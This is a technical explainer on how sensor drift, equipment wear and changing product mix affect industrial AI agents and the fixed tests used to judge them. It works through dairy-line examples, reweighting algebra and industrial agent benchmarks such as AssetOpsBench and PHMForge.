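# AI agents in changing factories: sensor drift, equipment wear and shifts in product mix

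## How production conditions change around an AI agent

An industrial AI agent is software that reads data from a plant and chooses actions or recommendations over several steps. Some agents run on a language model, and others are controllers that learned their behaviour from plant data or a simulator. Engineers develop and test them on records from one period of the plant's operation, but the plant keeps changing afterwards. As sensors age, they give different readings for the same true temperature. As machines wear, the same command has a different effect. The mix of products that customers order also changes, for example between June and December.

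A process is non-stationary when the probabilities that govern it change over time. For an agent, these include the probabilities of what it observes and of what follows from its actions. Engineers usually judge agents with a fixed test, a set of cases and scoring rules that they record once and reuse unchanged. But the plant's owner is affected by the deployed error, which is the agent's average loss on the cases the plant produces now. This error can rise even when the agent and its test score do not change.

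### Agents, controllers and the models they call

*Industrial Agentic AI* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2026) divides industrial agents into software-based ones, which work through databases and engineering programs, and embodied ones, which have a physical body such as a robot or a machine tool. The survey describes current applications as being at an early stage and often tied to predefined workflows. It lists five main obstacles to wider use, one of which is that agents adapt poorly to drifting data and changing equipment.

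Maintenance is a typical job for agents built on language models. *An LLM-Agentic Framework for Intelligent Work Order Management in Industrial Maintenance* (Zhou and Patel, 2026) describes an IBM agent for chillers, which supply cold water for cooling. An engineer types a request that names a machine, a task and a period. The language model writes Python code, runs it on the maintenance records, checks the output, and either writes more code or answers. The answer may recommend a work order, the instruction that sends a technician to the machine. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026) covers one step of this work, in which the language model recommends what the technician should do after a rule written by engineers raises an alert, for example because a temperature has passed a limit. According to Chemical Processing's *Schneider Electric, NVIDIA and HPE Develop Industrial AI Agents*, the agents that these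 three suppliers announced in October 2026 should recommend corrective actions or even start them, with plant staff still in charge of critical decisions.

A learned controller sets the equipment itself. At a synthetic-rubber materials plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, operators of one distillation tower used to adjust two valves about every 15 minutes to keep the liquid level steady while recovering as much waste heat as possible. Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, an article sponsored by the automation company Yokogawa, describes how Yokogawa and the plant's owner, ENEOS Materials, gave this task to a controller. They trained it by reinforcement learning (trial and error towards a numerical reward) on a simulator of the plant. For six months, operators reviewed its suggestions and typed in the ones they accepted. After that, the controller adjusted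 the valves directly, within fixed limits and with the existing alarms and interlocks still active.

Both kinds of agent may use a predictive model, which turns inputs into an estimate and takes no action. *AssetOpsBench* (Patel, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) is a test environment for language-model agents that look after data-centre cooling. It gives one agent access to telemetry (the stream of sensor readings from the equipment), another to failure records, a third to a pretrained forecasting model and a fourth to work orders. One scenario asks for a chiller's energy use in a coming week. The chiller had been off for days and its power reading was zero throughout, so the agent should answer that the data do not support a forecast. If it passed the zeros to the forecasting model, it would get a worthless estimate.

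People who make the final choice themselves can depend on a model in the same way. *Robust and Reliable AI for Predictive Quality in Semiconductor Materials Manufacturing* (Gao, Perathoner and colleagues, 2026) studies a model at the chemical company Merck that estimates the quality of a finished batch from tests on its raw materials, so that staff can pick which lots to combine. If such a model becomes outdated, a recommendation based on it can be wrong even when the reasoning is sound. Evidence about plain predictive models is therefore relevant to agents, though it does not show how an agent would cope with a bad tool.

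### Ageing sensors, worn machines, different orders

Sensor drift is a slow change in what a sensor reads for the same true value. *VIM3 4.21 instrumental drift*, an entry in the international vocabulary of measurement maintained by the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM), limits the term to changes caused by the instrument's own properties. It excludes changes caused by the quantity being measured or by any recognised outside influence.

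Instruments can become inaccurate on their own, and the thermocouple is one example. Its two wires, made of different metals, produce a voltage that depends on the temperature difference along them. The University of Cambridge's *Drift* gives the example of a new thermocouple that produces 30 microvolts per degree along its whole length. After 500 hours with its tip at 1,000 °C, the stretch of wire between 400 and 600 °C produces 40. The extra 10 microvolts per degree over 200 degrees add 2 millivolts, so an instrument still converting at the old rate would read about 67 degrees too high. Oxidation, contamination and changes in the metal's crystal structure all cause this drift. A damaged stretch adds no error if its temperature is uniform, so the size of the drift depends on how the wire sits in the furnace as well as on its age.

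A food plant would more likely use a platinum resistance thermometer, which measures temperature through the electrical resistance of a piece of platinum. In a common type, resistance rises by about 0.4 ohm per degree, so an unnoticed drift of 0.4 ohm shifts the reading by about one degree. Factories often expose these thermometers to mechanical shock, vibration and moisture. *Mercury Thermometer Alternatives*, from the US standards agency NIST, warns that shock and vibration make them drift and that moisture degrades those without a hermetic seal.

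Chemical sensors are more exposed to damage because they have to touch the process they measure. *Advancing MEMS Gas Sensors Through Intelligent Sensing Architectures and Stability Enhancement Strategies* attributes long-term drift in miniature gas sensors to ageing of the sensing material and poisoning of its surface, among other causes, and notes that humidity and repeated heating and cooling speed these up. *Portable Sensing Systems in Biological and Chemical Analyses* adds oils, dust, solvents and corrosive vapours as causes at industrial sites. Fitting a reference channel beside the sensing channel may not fully correct for drift, because the two can age at different rates, as *Microwave Sensors for Dielectric Characterization* points out.

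A drifting sensor and a changing product can look alike to downstream software. *Miniaturized Electronic Noses for Food Quality and Safety* describes sensor arrays that monitor an oil over weeks as it turns rancid, where a shift in the signal may come from the oil or from the array. The review counts humidity among the causes of drift, but a known humidity effect would not qualify under the metrologists' definition. The difference matters in practice because a humidity effect can disappear when the air dries, while the effects of ageing remain.

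Equipment wear is physical ageing that changes how a machine responds to the same command. Friction is the most familiar cause. Störck, Hartmann and colleagues (2026), in *Space-Sampled Value Decay*, describe transport systems that move parts around a plant on independent carts. The bearings and rollers wear slowly, and some carts travel much more than others, so a controller has to expect a different response from each. They add that a plant usually has only one such system, so a learning controller has no unworn copy to compare it with. Fouling, the build-up of deposits on a surface, insulates a heat exchanger, so the steam valve has to open further to deliver the same heat. Cutting tools go blunt, and the machine around them ages too. Jourdan (2024), in *Addressing Concept Drift in Machine Learning-Based Monitoring of Manufacturing Processes*, found that ageing components in a milling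 machine had shifted the data between one run of experiments and the next.

Maintenance can alter a process as well as restore it. Gao and colleagues list it among the things that subtly change a process, along with wear, ageing raw materials and small modifications that engineers make for efficiency. The largest single event in their five years of data was a supplier moving production of one raw material to a different site. About 30% of the batches reflect that transition.

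Product mix, the shares of different products in a plant's output over a given period, changes with the season and the market. *Dairy Products* (2025), from the US Department of Agriculture (USDA), reports that US plants made 64.9 million gallons of regular hard ice cream in June 2025. By December, output had fallen by a quarter to 48.9 million gallons, USDA figures show. Butter has a different seasonal pattern. Its output was highest in March, at 229 million pounds, and lowest in August, at 176 million, according to USDA's *Dairy Products 2025 Summary* (2026). These are national totals, and output at a single plant may vary far more or hardly at all.

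Seasonal changes also tend to arrive together. Demand for cream rises in summer, when the air is warmer and heat stress can cut the cows' milk production, according to The Dairy Site's *Iowa State University* article on ice cream. Yokogawa (2023) reports that the outside temperature at the Yokkaichi tower varies by about 40 °C over the year and that the composition of the feed changes daily. If an agent does worse in July, the drop could therefore have several causes.

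### Covariate shift and concept drift

Statistics offers a way to sort these changes by their effect on a model. Let x stand for the inputs, such as temperature, pressure and valve position, and y for the correct answer, such as whether the batch is good. The joint probability of the two splits into a product:

$$P(x,y) = P(y \mid x)\,P(x)$$

P(x) describes how often each input occurs. P(y|x) describes how often each answer is correct for a given input. Covariate shift is a change in P(x) while P(y|x) stays the same. Concept drift is a change in P(y|x).

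Jourdan gives factory examples of covariate shift and concept drift for a model that predicts product quality from process measurements. If temperature readings run slightly higher in summer and quality does not suffer, the shift is covariate: the model receives unfamiliar inputs, but the relation between readings and quality still holds. If the sensors lose their calibration, a given reading no longer goes with the same quality, and the relation the model learned is out of date. Jourdan warns that usage varies. Many authors, Jourdan included, use "concept drift" for any change in the joint probability, while Gao and colleagues use "data drift" for a change in the inputs. The narrow sense of concept drift, a change in the relation itself, is more useful here because the two changes affect a model differently. A model that had the relation exactly right would be wrong after concept drift.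 After a covariate shift it would still have the relation right, although its average error could rise if harder cases became more common.

Sensor drift is mainly a form of concept drift, because the same reading now corresponds to a different true state. It usually causes covariate shift too. If a thermometer starts reading two degrees high while the true temperatures follow the same pattern as before, all the readings shift up by two degrees.

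Wear can cause covariate shift or change the relation between inputs and outcomes, P(y|x). Suppose a model predicts bearing failure from vibration. Strong vibration becomes more common as the machine ages, and if a given level still indicates the same risk, this is covariate shift. If a loosened mounting makes the whole machine shake more, the same level no longer indicates the same risk, so P(y|x) has changed. For a controller, the natural x is the current state and the command, and y is the next state. Wear then changes P(y|x) directly, because the same command in the same state produces a different next state.

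With product mix, everything depends on whether the model can see which product is running. If the product code is among the inputs, a new mix only changes how often each code turns up. If it is missing, write k for the hidden product:

$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_k P(y \mid x,k)\,P(k \mid x)$$

When the product mix changes, the overall relation P(y|x) generally changes too, even if the relation for each product, P(y|x,k), is stable, because the overall relation is an average weighted by each product's share, P(k|x). A temperature that suited most of what the plant made in winter may suit less of what it makes in summer. A seasonal change in orders can therefore cause concept drift for a model that isn't given the product code, even if nothing in the plant has aged. Changes in raw materials or weather can have the same effect if the property that matters isn't measured and given to the model.

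### Timing, late answers and feedback

Changes also differ in how they unfold over time. Gradual change comes from slow degradation, such as an ageing sensor. Sudden change comes from a sensor failure, a new supplier or a repair. Recurring change returns to an earlier state, as a product mix does each year, so an old model or old data may become useful again. (Jourdan also lists incremental change, and links both it and recurring change to new batches, materials and product variants.) These types can combine, as when fouling builds up gradually over hours, disappears suddenly at the next wash and then recurs. Zhou and Patel plot one chiller's maintenance for 2017, with planned work spread fairly evenly over the year and corrective repairs clustered in summer. One year of data from one machine cannot establish a seasonal cycle, though chillers do work hardest in hot weather.

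Checking whether an agent is still right requires outcome labels, which record what turned out to be true in each case, such as a laboratory result or a confirmed failure. At the Merck plant each batch gets a quality test, but the plant typically makes only three or four batches a week, so evidence of a sudden change takes days or weeks to accumulate. A bearing may run for years before its one label is available. If a technician replaces a part on an agent's advice, nobody can see whether it would have failed. The records can also be poor. The chiller work orders in Zhou and Patel's data were free text, often incomplete and full of jargon. Zhou and Patel used language models and an industry standard to draw up 137 failure and maintenance codes, and then had to attach these to the old orders.

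Late labels also limit conformal prediction, a method that puts intervals around predictions so that the intervals contain the true value at a chosen rate. The guarantee holds if past and new cases are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, but in an ageing plant the order does carry information.

In a closed loop, the agent's actions change the measurements it reads next. The Yokkaichi controller moves a valve, the level in the tower responds, and the new level is the controller's next input. Advice can create a looser loop. If staff avoid the raw-material lots that a model rates badly, the model never gets labels for those lots. Direct control can hide sensor drift almost completely, because a controller that holds a faulty reading at its target keeps the reading normal while the true value moves away from the target.

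Plants therefore need information from outside the loop. A reference check compares a sensor or machine with a trusted standard. A monitor is a procedure that tracks a deployed agent and its plant and raises an alarm when performance is likely to have fallen. It must also account for changes to the agent. Yokogawa stressed in a 2023 announcement that the same control model could stay in use after modifications to the plant, but the company's *"A world's first" is now routine* reports that a new version went into operation in April 2022, after a scheduled shutdown. The long run at Yokkaichi therefore involved more than one version of the model.

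### An example plant

On an imaginary dairy line, one heater processes ice cream mix, eggnog and chocolate milk in turn. Each product flows past metal plates heated by steam on the other side, then through a tube that keeps it hot for a set time. An agent keeps the product at 80 °C as it leaves the heater. Every few seconds, it reads the outlet thermometer, the flow rate and the position of the steam valve, then adjusts the valve. It can also look up the current product in the production schedule and draft work orders to clean the plates or check the thermometer.

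A pasteurization temperature of 80 °C is realistic. The US federal rule in eCFR's *Mandatory pasteurization for all milk and milk products in final package form* allows eggnog to be pasteurized at 80 °C for 25 seconds, and Michigan Legislature's *MCL 288 735* gives the same figures for frozen dessert mix. Sweetened milk needs only 75 °C for 15 seconds. A real plant would run somewhat above the legal minimum, but 80 °C is a convenient round figure.

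The line runs mostly ice cream mix in early summer. It runs eggnog from autumn through the holidays, and chocolate milk sells all year. The products differ in thickness and fat content, so the same valve position does not heat them equally. Milk solids bake onto the plates during a shift, and the crew washes them off at the end. The valve and pump age over years. The platinum thermometer is on a pipe that vibrates and gets hosed down. A second thermometer, which the agent does not read, hangs beside it for reference checks. The laboratory tests samples from every batch and returns the results several days later.

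## What a fixed test can show when the plant changes

An unchanged agent should get the same score on the same test in September and December, whatever has happened in the plant in between. Engineers can therefore use the test to check for changes in the agent, but not in the plant. Some algebra shows how to separate the effects of these two kinds of change, and when old test cases can still help to estimate an agent's error in a plant that has changed.

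### Two parts of a change in error

Let f stand for an agent, including its model, prompts, code and tools. Give each case a loss, for example 1 if the agent makes an error and 0 if it does not. The deployed error at time t is the expected loss under that period's conditions:

$$R_t(f)=\mathbb{E}_t[\ell(f)]$$

For an agent that acts over several steps, one case is a complete run, and the loss depends on the combined result of its actions.

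Call the agent that engineers tested at the start f₀ and the agent now in use fₜ. Subtracting and adding R₀(fₜ), the error that the current agent would have had in the original plant, splits the change in deployed error in two:

$$R_t(f_t)-R_0(f_0)=\big[R_0(f_t)-R_0(f_0)\big]+\big[R_t(f_t)-R_0(f_t)\big]$$

The first bracket is the effect of changing the agent while keeping the plant as it was, and the second is the effect of changing the plant while keeping the current agent.

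A fixed test with n cases produces an average loss:

$$\hat R_0(f)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell_i(f)$$

If the cases were a fair sample of the original plant, this average estimates R₀(f), so running both agents through the test estimates the first bracket. The test can't estimate the second bracket, which contains Rₜ, because nothing in the stored cases depends on present conditions. If two plants were identical at the time of the test and one now has a drifting thermometer, the same agent gets the same score for both, so no analysis of the score could reveal which plant has the bad thermometer.

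The size of the second bracket depends on the agent as well as on the plant. Landers (2026), in *Jacobian-Velocity Bounds for Deployment Risk Under Covariate Drift*, studies a predictive model that stays frozen while its inputs drift. Write r(t) for the model's error at time t. Let s be the speed at which the drift moves the model's output, which is the slope of the output in the direction of the drift times the speed of the drift. Under some smoothness assumptions, the variance of r over a deployment of length T has an upper bound:

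$$\mathrm{Var}(r)\le\left(\frac{\beta T}{\pi}\right)^2\overline{s^2}$$

The bar stands for an average over the deployment, and β links changes in output to changes in error. The same drift in temperature readings could therefore be harmless to a model that barely uses temperature and serious for one that depends on it. The theorem applies only to covariate shift, and even there engineers could not tell how much the model's error has grown just by measuring how far the inputs have moved.

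### Four combinations of agent and plant

| | Plant unchanged | Plant changed |
|---|---|---|
| Agent unchanged | The score stays the same, and so does the deployed error. | The score stays the same. The deployed error may rise or fall. |
| Agent changed | The score changes by about as much as the deployed error. | The score shows the new agent's effect in the old plant. The deployed error may change by a different amount, or in the other direction. |

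(A language-model agent may answer the same case differently on two runs, so in practice "the same" means the same apart from random variation.)

The top right cell is the dangerous one, because an unchanged score looks reassuring. The same situation can arise with purely digital agents. *SoK* (2026), a survey of reusable skills for language-model agents, notes that a correctly written skill can start to fail when a tool, data format or surrounding workflow changes, even though the skill itself is unchanged. The survey found that few current systems check for this.

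In the bottom right cell, the score can even point the wrong way. Suppose a worn steam valve passes less steam at each position, and engineers retrain the agent to open it further. Their fixed test is a simulator of the plant with the valve as it was when new. There the retrained agent overshoots. With invented figures:

| | Original plant | Worn plant |
|---|---|---|
| Old agent | 4% | 9% |
| Retrained agent | 7% | 5% |

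Retraining raised the error on the fixed test from 4% to 7% but cut the error in the real plant from 9% to 5%. The formula still gives the correct total change of one point, with plus three for the agent and minus two for the plant. Changing the plant first, instead of the agent, is equally valid and gives plus five for the plant and minus four for the agent. The two orders agree if only the agent or only the plant has changed. If both have changed, engineers choosing which agent to run today need the error rates in the current plant (the right-hand column), but a fixed test can supply only those in the original plant (the left-hand column).

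### The same agent with a different product mix

The imaginary dairy line illustrates the top right cell. A batch counts as an error if its true temperature at the heater outlet goes outside 79–81 °C. Suppose the agent makes errors on 2% of ice cream mix batches, 5% of chocolate milk batches and 20% of eggnog batches. Engineers record the test in September, when the first eggnog orders arrive. By December, eggnog is the largest product.

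| Product | Error rate | September share | December share | Errors in September | Errors in December |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ice cream mix | 2% | 70% | 30% | 1.40% | 0.60% |
| Chocolate milk | 5% | 25% | 30% | 1.25% | 1.50% |
| Eggnog | 20% | 5% | 40% | 1.00% | 8.00% |
| All batches | | | | 3.65% | 10.10% |

The last two columns show each product's error rate multiplied by its share. Of every 1,000 batches, about 37 went wrong in September and 101 in December. The agent and its error rate on each product stayed the same. A test with the September shares would still give an error rate of 3.65%.

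Which agent is better can also depend on the mix. A second agent might have error rates of 4%, 6% and 8% on the same three products. It would make errors on 4.7% of September's batches, more than the first agent, but on 6.2% of December's, far fewer than the first agent. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) makes the general point for benchmarks whose cases range from easy to hard. An average score implies a choice of weights, and if these differ from the weights in the intended use, they can distort or reverse the comparison between two models.

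An average can also stay steady while errors on one product rise. If eggnog errors doubled to 40% while the shares moved to 75/22/3, the overall error would be 3.8%, close to September's 3.65%. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2025) describes a model for predicting hospital readmissions that might be 85% accurate at one hospital and 83% at another, a small gap that could hide a harmful decline for one group of patients. Separate scores for each product would avoid this problem, though a fixed test would still give September's figure for each of them.

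### Reweighting old cases

The engineers could have predicted December's 10.1% without waiting for new outcome labels. Suppose their test has 2,000 cases: 1,400 of ice cream mix with 28 errors, 500 of chocolate milk with 25, and 100 of eggnog with 20. That makes 73 errors, or 3.65%. They then weight each case by its product's new share divided by its old share, which is 30/70 for ice cream mix, 30/25 for chocolate milk and 40/5 for eggnog. The weighted errors are 12, 30 and 160, which total 202 out of 2,000, or 10.1%.

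This is importance weighting. Sugiyama, Krauledat and Müller (2007), in *Covariate Shift Adaptation by Importance Weighted Cross Validation*, proved that the corresponding version of cross-validation (testing a model on data held out from its training) gives an almost unbiased estimate of error for any loss function and any kind of model. The central step is short. Write e(x) for the agent's expected loss at input x. If the relation between inputs and correct answers has not changed, e(x) hasn't either, and the old probabilities cancel:

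$$\sum_x P_0(x)\,\frac{P_t(x)}{P_0(x)}\,e(x)=\sum_x P_t(x)\,e(x)=R_t(f)$$

In a simulated regression problem with covariate shift, Sugiyama and colleagues used both weighted and ordinary cross-validation to choose between versions of a model. The versions chosen by weighted cross-validation had an average error of 0.077 on new data, against 0.356 for those chosen by ordinary cross-validation.

A factory can often get good weights from its production schedule, which lists what it makes. *Aligning Validation with Deployment in Spatial Prediction* (2026) uses a similar shortcut for maps and other spatial models, matching a few known totals instead of estimating the full distribution of inputs. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) proposes that benchmark publishers add scores reweighted to typical uses. The weights can use anything engineers recorded for each test case, so engineers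 could reweight by product even if the agent isn't given the product code.

The December estimate is less precise, however, because it depends mostly on 100 eggnog cases, of which the agent got 20 wrong. Its standard error is about 1.6 percentage points, compared with 0.4 for the original score. By a common rule of thumb, the 2,000 weighted cases are equivalent to about 540 equally weighted ones.

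Plant records lose further value because neighbouring cases resemble each other. Zaytsev, Koldasbayeva and Serov (2026), in *Reliable Risk Estimation with Kernel Mean Matching under Dependent Sampling*, show how to account for this by replacing the number of cases with a smaller effective number. If the correlation between successive cases is 0.5 and halves with each further step, the effective number for a long record is about a third of the actual number. In their bound on the estimate's error, the number of cases needed also grows with the square of the largest weight given to any case. The bound describes the worst case, but it explains why a product that was rare in the old records makes estimation so difficult.

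Weights for temperature or humidity are harder to get than product shares, since engineers must estimate them from data. *Certify or Refuse* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of this estimation on systems that may decline to answer some questions. Its method either guarantees that the system will answer a set share of new questions with few enough mistakes, or gives no guarantee. None of the guarantees failed, but the method gave one in only 8 of 1,024 simulated settings with estimated weights, compared with 583 with exact weights.

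### When old cases stop helping

Singh and colleagues use a split that shows what reweighting leaves out. For an unchanged agent, write e₀(x) and eₜ(x) for its expected loss at input x under the old and the new relation between inputs and correct answers:

$$R_t(f)-R_0(f)=\sum_x\big[P_t(x)-P_0(x)\big]e_0(x)+\sum_x P_t(x)\big[e_t(x)-e_0(x)\big]$$

The first sum is the effect of covariate shift, which reweighting the old cases recovers. The second is the effect of concept drift, which was zero in the product-mix example because each product's error rate stayed constant. When it isn't zero, it can't be estimated from the old cases, because their labels reflect the old relation between inputs and labels.

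Suppose the dairy line's outlet thermometer starts reading two degrees high. The agent keeps the reading at 80 °C, so the product leaves at 78 °C and nearly every batch is an error. The readings still look much as they did in September, so if the product mix is also the same, the weights are all close to 1 and the reweighted estimate stays near 3.65%, while the deployed error approaches 100%.

Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, compared the two situations directly, although with customers of a music-streaming service instead of machines. Their model predicts which customers will cancel. In one experiment, customers really became less active. In another, a simulated database fault recorded zero activity for a random half of them. Leest and colleagues then estimated the model's F1 score, a measure of accuracy from 0 to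 1, and compared each estimate with the true value:

| Method | Error when customers changed | Error when records were faulty | Error when both happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assume nothing changed | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.06 |
| Reweight old cases | 0.01 | 0.16 | 0.11 |
| Match new records to old labels | 0.41 | 0.05 | 0.36 |

Reweighting was excellent when the customers had really changed, but worse than doing nothing when the records were faulty. In the faulty records, many customers with zero recorded activity were still active, but reweighting treated them like the inactive customers in the old data. The third method, which assumes that only the recording has changed, failed when the customers themselves had changed. A dairy that mistook a bad thermometer for a change in the product could expect the same kind of error as reweighting made, though the size would differ.

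*When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (2026) reaches the same conclusion about language models that imitate consumers in market research. New weights can fix a simulated panel that has too many young urban shoppers, but not a model that exaggerates how much those shoppers want to buy. This limit matters more if concept drift is common, and *Explaining Concept Shift with Interpretable Feature Attribution* (2025) cites earlier work that found it to be the main cause of lost performance across a wide range of real examples. That finding may not carry over to factories, where product shares can swing by a large factor within months.

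Reweighting fails for a new product because the product's old share is zero, so the formula for its weight divides by zero. Suppose an oat drink makes up 20% of January's batches and the other products keep their December proportions relative to one another. The error rate estimated from the old cases is 10.1% for the other 80% of batches, which adds about 8 percentage points to the total. The oat drink could add anything from 0 to 20 points, so the total could be anywhere from 8% to 28%. More September data would not narrow that range. Leaving out the oat drink would give a precise estimate, but only for the other products. *DOLCE* (2025), a paper on judging decision rules from logged data, raises the same objection to trimming away unfamiliar cases, which are often the ones people want to know about.

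The remedy depends on which part of the error has grown. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) divides a loss of performance into three terms: familiar cases that were always hard and have become more common, a changed relation between inputs and answers, and cases that were rare or absent before. In the paper's example, a model trained to predict employment in West Virginia is 70% accurate there and 61% accurate in Maryland. For the first term, the paper suggests retraining on reweighted old data. The second may require new labels or additional inputs, and the third requires examples of the unfamiliar cases. Computing the split requires some labelled cases from the new conditions.

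### Stress cases for expected changes

Engineers can foresee many changes and include them in the test. They know that eggnog season comes every autumn and that thermometers drift, so they can add extra eggnog batches and simulated thermometer faults. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) takes a similar approach to testing methods that detect unfamiliar conditions around learned controllers. It gradually changes a simulated machine's behaviour over 200 steps to represent loss of lubricant or stiffening joints.

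Testing an agent on varied cases can expose weaknesses. In *Beyond Static Leaderboards*, Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues (2026) collect results for language-model agents in industrial maintenance. In one study, the success rate fell from 84.1% on bearings to 42.7% on motors, with tasks in the same format. This difference matters to a plant that plans to extend its agent from bearings to motors. Patel and colleagues recommend ranking agents by how well their order on familiar cases predicts their order on held-out cases, other equipment and reworded requests. They say they don't yet have data linking such rankings to results in real plants, such as how often operators override the agent.

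A stress case estimates the agent's error under one imagined condition. The estimate applies to the deployed agent only if the plant is in that condition now. A simulated fault could show the dairy's engineers that the agent fails when its thermometer reads two degrees high, and they might decide to compare the two thermometers every week. They would have to make that comparison to find out whether the thermometer has drifted.

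A test also cannot include every combination of changes. Three products, five thermometer errors, five levels of deposits on the plates and five stages of valve wear already make 375 conditions. The test leaves out any change that nobody thought of. The largest event in the Merck data, a supplier's move to another site, could easily have been one of these.

Searching an existing test for weak spots has the same limit. *Selection-Aware Stress Testing for Interactive Agents* (Xu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) looks for mixtures of tasks in which an agent loses its advantage, then checks the result on separate tasks. The method covers "represented task types and allowed shifts, not absent tasks". The check on separate tasks also matters. Adding a planning and verification step to one model improved success by 3.75 percentage points on 40 tasks that required language-model agents to use tools, but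 gave no gain on another 40 tasks.

### Using a fixed test to catch a changed agent

Keeping the test cases fixed makes it easier to detect a change in the agent. Suppose the dairy's agent fails on 73 of the 2,000 test cases, and an updated version fails on the same 73 and 20 more. Since the cases are identical, those 20 new failures are strong evidence that the update made the agent worse. If engineers had tested the two versions on separate samples of 2,000 cases, the difference between 73 and 93 failures could easily have been due to chance. And if they had drawn the second sample from a later month, they could not have told whether the agent had become worse or the cases had become harder.

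*Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends rerunning a frozen set of important cases and past failures whenever engineers change the language model, the prompts, the way the system searches documents, or a large part of the documents. *Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents* (2026) adds changes to the agent's tools to that list. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti and Oyinloye, 2026) warns that a company hosting a model may update it without changing its version name. A plant that relies on such a model could miss the change, so running the test on a regular schedule as well would help. Chishti and Oyinloye also found that tests aimed at specific risks can reveal failures that an overall score misses, so the dairy should look at its eggnog results separately even when the average is steady.

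Testing a controller requires one more precaution, because a recorded case contains only the temperatures that followed the old agent's valve settings. If the new agent would have opened the valve further, the record does not show what would have happened next. *DOLCE* describes this as a lack of overlap, meaning that logged data can support an estimate only for actions that the old decision rule sometimes took. Engineers can avoid this problem with a simulator, which calculates the consequences of any valve setting. But if they never update the simulator, they will test the new agent with clean plates and an unworn valve, even after the real equipment has fouled and worn.

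## What current tests of industrial agents measure

Most public tests of language-model agents for industry consist of questions about stored plant records. The agent searches the records with software tools and gets a score for its answer. Such a test can include many machines, faults and question wordings. Whether it also covers change over time depends on where the records come from and how the designers use them.

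### AssetOpsBench

The records in AssetOpsBench come from a real data centre. Patel and colleagues worked with reliability engineers for 18 months to write 141 scenarios about four chillers and two air handlers, which blow cooled air through a building. The agents can search 2.3 million sensor readings, 53 entries on how parts fail, and about 4,200 work orders covering 11 years. Patel and colleagues also examined 135 public industrial datasets and found only one that included work orders or other operational context.

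Each scenario comes with a written description of a good answer. For the forecast question about the idle chiller in the week of 27 April 2020, the answer must also show that the agent used the right site, dates and power sensor. A second language model, Llama 4 Maverick, reads the question, the description and the agent's full record of steps, and gives scores between 0 and 1 for completing the task, retrieving the right data and checking the result. Patel and colleagues run this model five times on each record and average the scores. They also compare the agent's wording with a reference plan, but warn that this measures overlap in text, not whether a diagnosis is right.

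The scoring relies on the sensor readings being correct. In the April 2020 example, the description treats the power sensor's zero readings as a sign that the chiller was off. If the sensor had failed while the chiller kept running, an agent that correctly questioned the readings could lose marks. Nobody can now check whether the sensor was working at the time.

The best of seven models, GPT-4.1, completed 65% of the tasks when it could choose each step after seeing the result of the last one, but only 38% when it had to plan the steps in advance. All seven date from spring 2025 or earlier, so these scores are a poor guide to current agents.

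Some of the scenarios involve change over time. Five use the long history of work orders for questions such as whether a yearly rise in repairs justifies replacing a machine. To answer, an agent has to find a trend in the records. This skill is useful, but the scenarios don't test whether an agent keeps working well after the plant changes, because the records and expected answers are the same in every run.

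Other scenarios may not depend on the plant's condition at all. In *Knowledge Graphs as the Missing Data Layer for LLM-Based Industrial Asset Operations*, Mandarapu and Kunkunuru (2026) tested rules that match each question to a prepared database query or answer, without a language model. The rules passed 99% of the 139 scenarios in an earlier release. Mandarapu and Kunkunuru, who appear to work for the vendor of the database they used, wrote the rules specifically for these types of question and graded them with a simpler scorer than the three-part judge. For 53 of the scenarios, the rules supplied general engineering knowledge without querying the plant's data, so a drifting sensor could not have affected those answers.

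### PHMForge

*PHMForge* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses 19 public datasets instead of one site's records. Its 99 scenarios cover eight classes of equipment, including aircraft engines, bearings, motors, gearboxes and lithium-ion batteries. Agents can call 39 tools, including published methods for diagnosing faults and estimating remaining life. The strongest agent, Claude Opus 4.6 running in the program Claude Code, solved 80.8% of the scenarios, but only 25% without the specialised tools.

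The drop from 84.1% on bearings to 42.7% on motors, mentioned earlier, also comes from PHMForge. In the 99-scenario version of the paper, 84.1% is the score on "in-distribution" scenarios, which may include more than bearings. The 42.7% is the score for an agent that moved from diagnosing bearings to diagnosing motors without any examples. PHMForge has only five motor scenarios, and Li and colleagues normally run each scenario three times, which gives 15 results. Six successes would be 40% and seven would be 46.7%, so the 42.7% must come from some other count or from partial credit. The gap is large enough to suggest a real weakness on motors, but five scenarios are too few to measure its size.

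Li and colleagues also tested the effect of loose wording on 24 battery scenarios, with three runs each. A precise request might name battery "B0005", while a loose one called it "Battery 5". One version of the agent could call the diagnostic tools, and another could only search written reports and manuals:

| Agent's access to data | Precise wording | Loose wording |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic tools | 91.7% | 80.6% |
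| Text search | 73.6% | 48.6% |

In *Beyond Static Leaderboards*, by Patel and colleagues, loose wording lowered the agent's success rate by 11 percentage points when it had tools and by 25 when text search replaced them. The 11-point drop is weak evidence of an effect, since the number of scenarios that the agent solved in all three runs fell only from 22 to 19. The paper reports that loose wording cut success from 80.6% to 48.6%, but both figures are for loose wording, and the difference between them comes from replacing the tools with text search.

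Many PHMForge scenarios are about wear. The main turbofan data come from simulated engines run until they fail, using a damage model published in 2008, and the battery data come from real cells as they lose capacity. An agent might have to estimate how many cycles a battery has left. It can therefore show that it understands wear, but only in machines whose whole history is already in the files.

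The battery data also show that the best tool can depend heavily on the individual unit. Li and colleagues compared six methods for predicting remaining life on three cells. On one cell, a neural network had an average error of 16.8 cycles, compared with 71.6 for a straight-line fit. On another, the neural network's error was 82 cycles and the straight-line fit's was 6.9. An agent that had learned to prefer the neural network on the first cell would have done badly on the other.

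Recognising that no tool is suitable is harder to test with PHMForge. Human experts tried every scenario before release, and Li and colleagues revised or discarded any that the experts could not solve with the available tools. But when a plant changes, a tool that used to work may stop working, and the agent has to notice. (One of the battery tools can tell a faulty sensor from real ageing, but the agent only has to call it.)

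### The CODS 2025 competition

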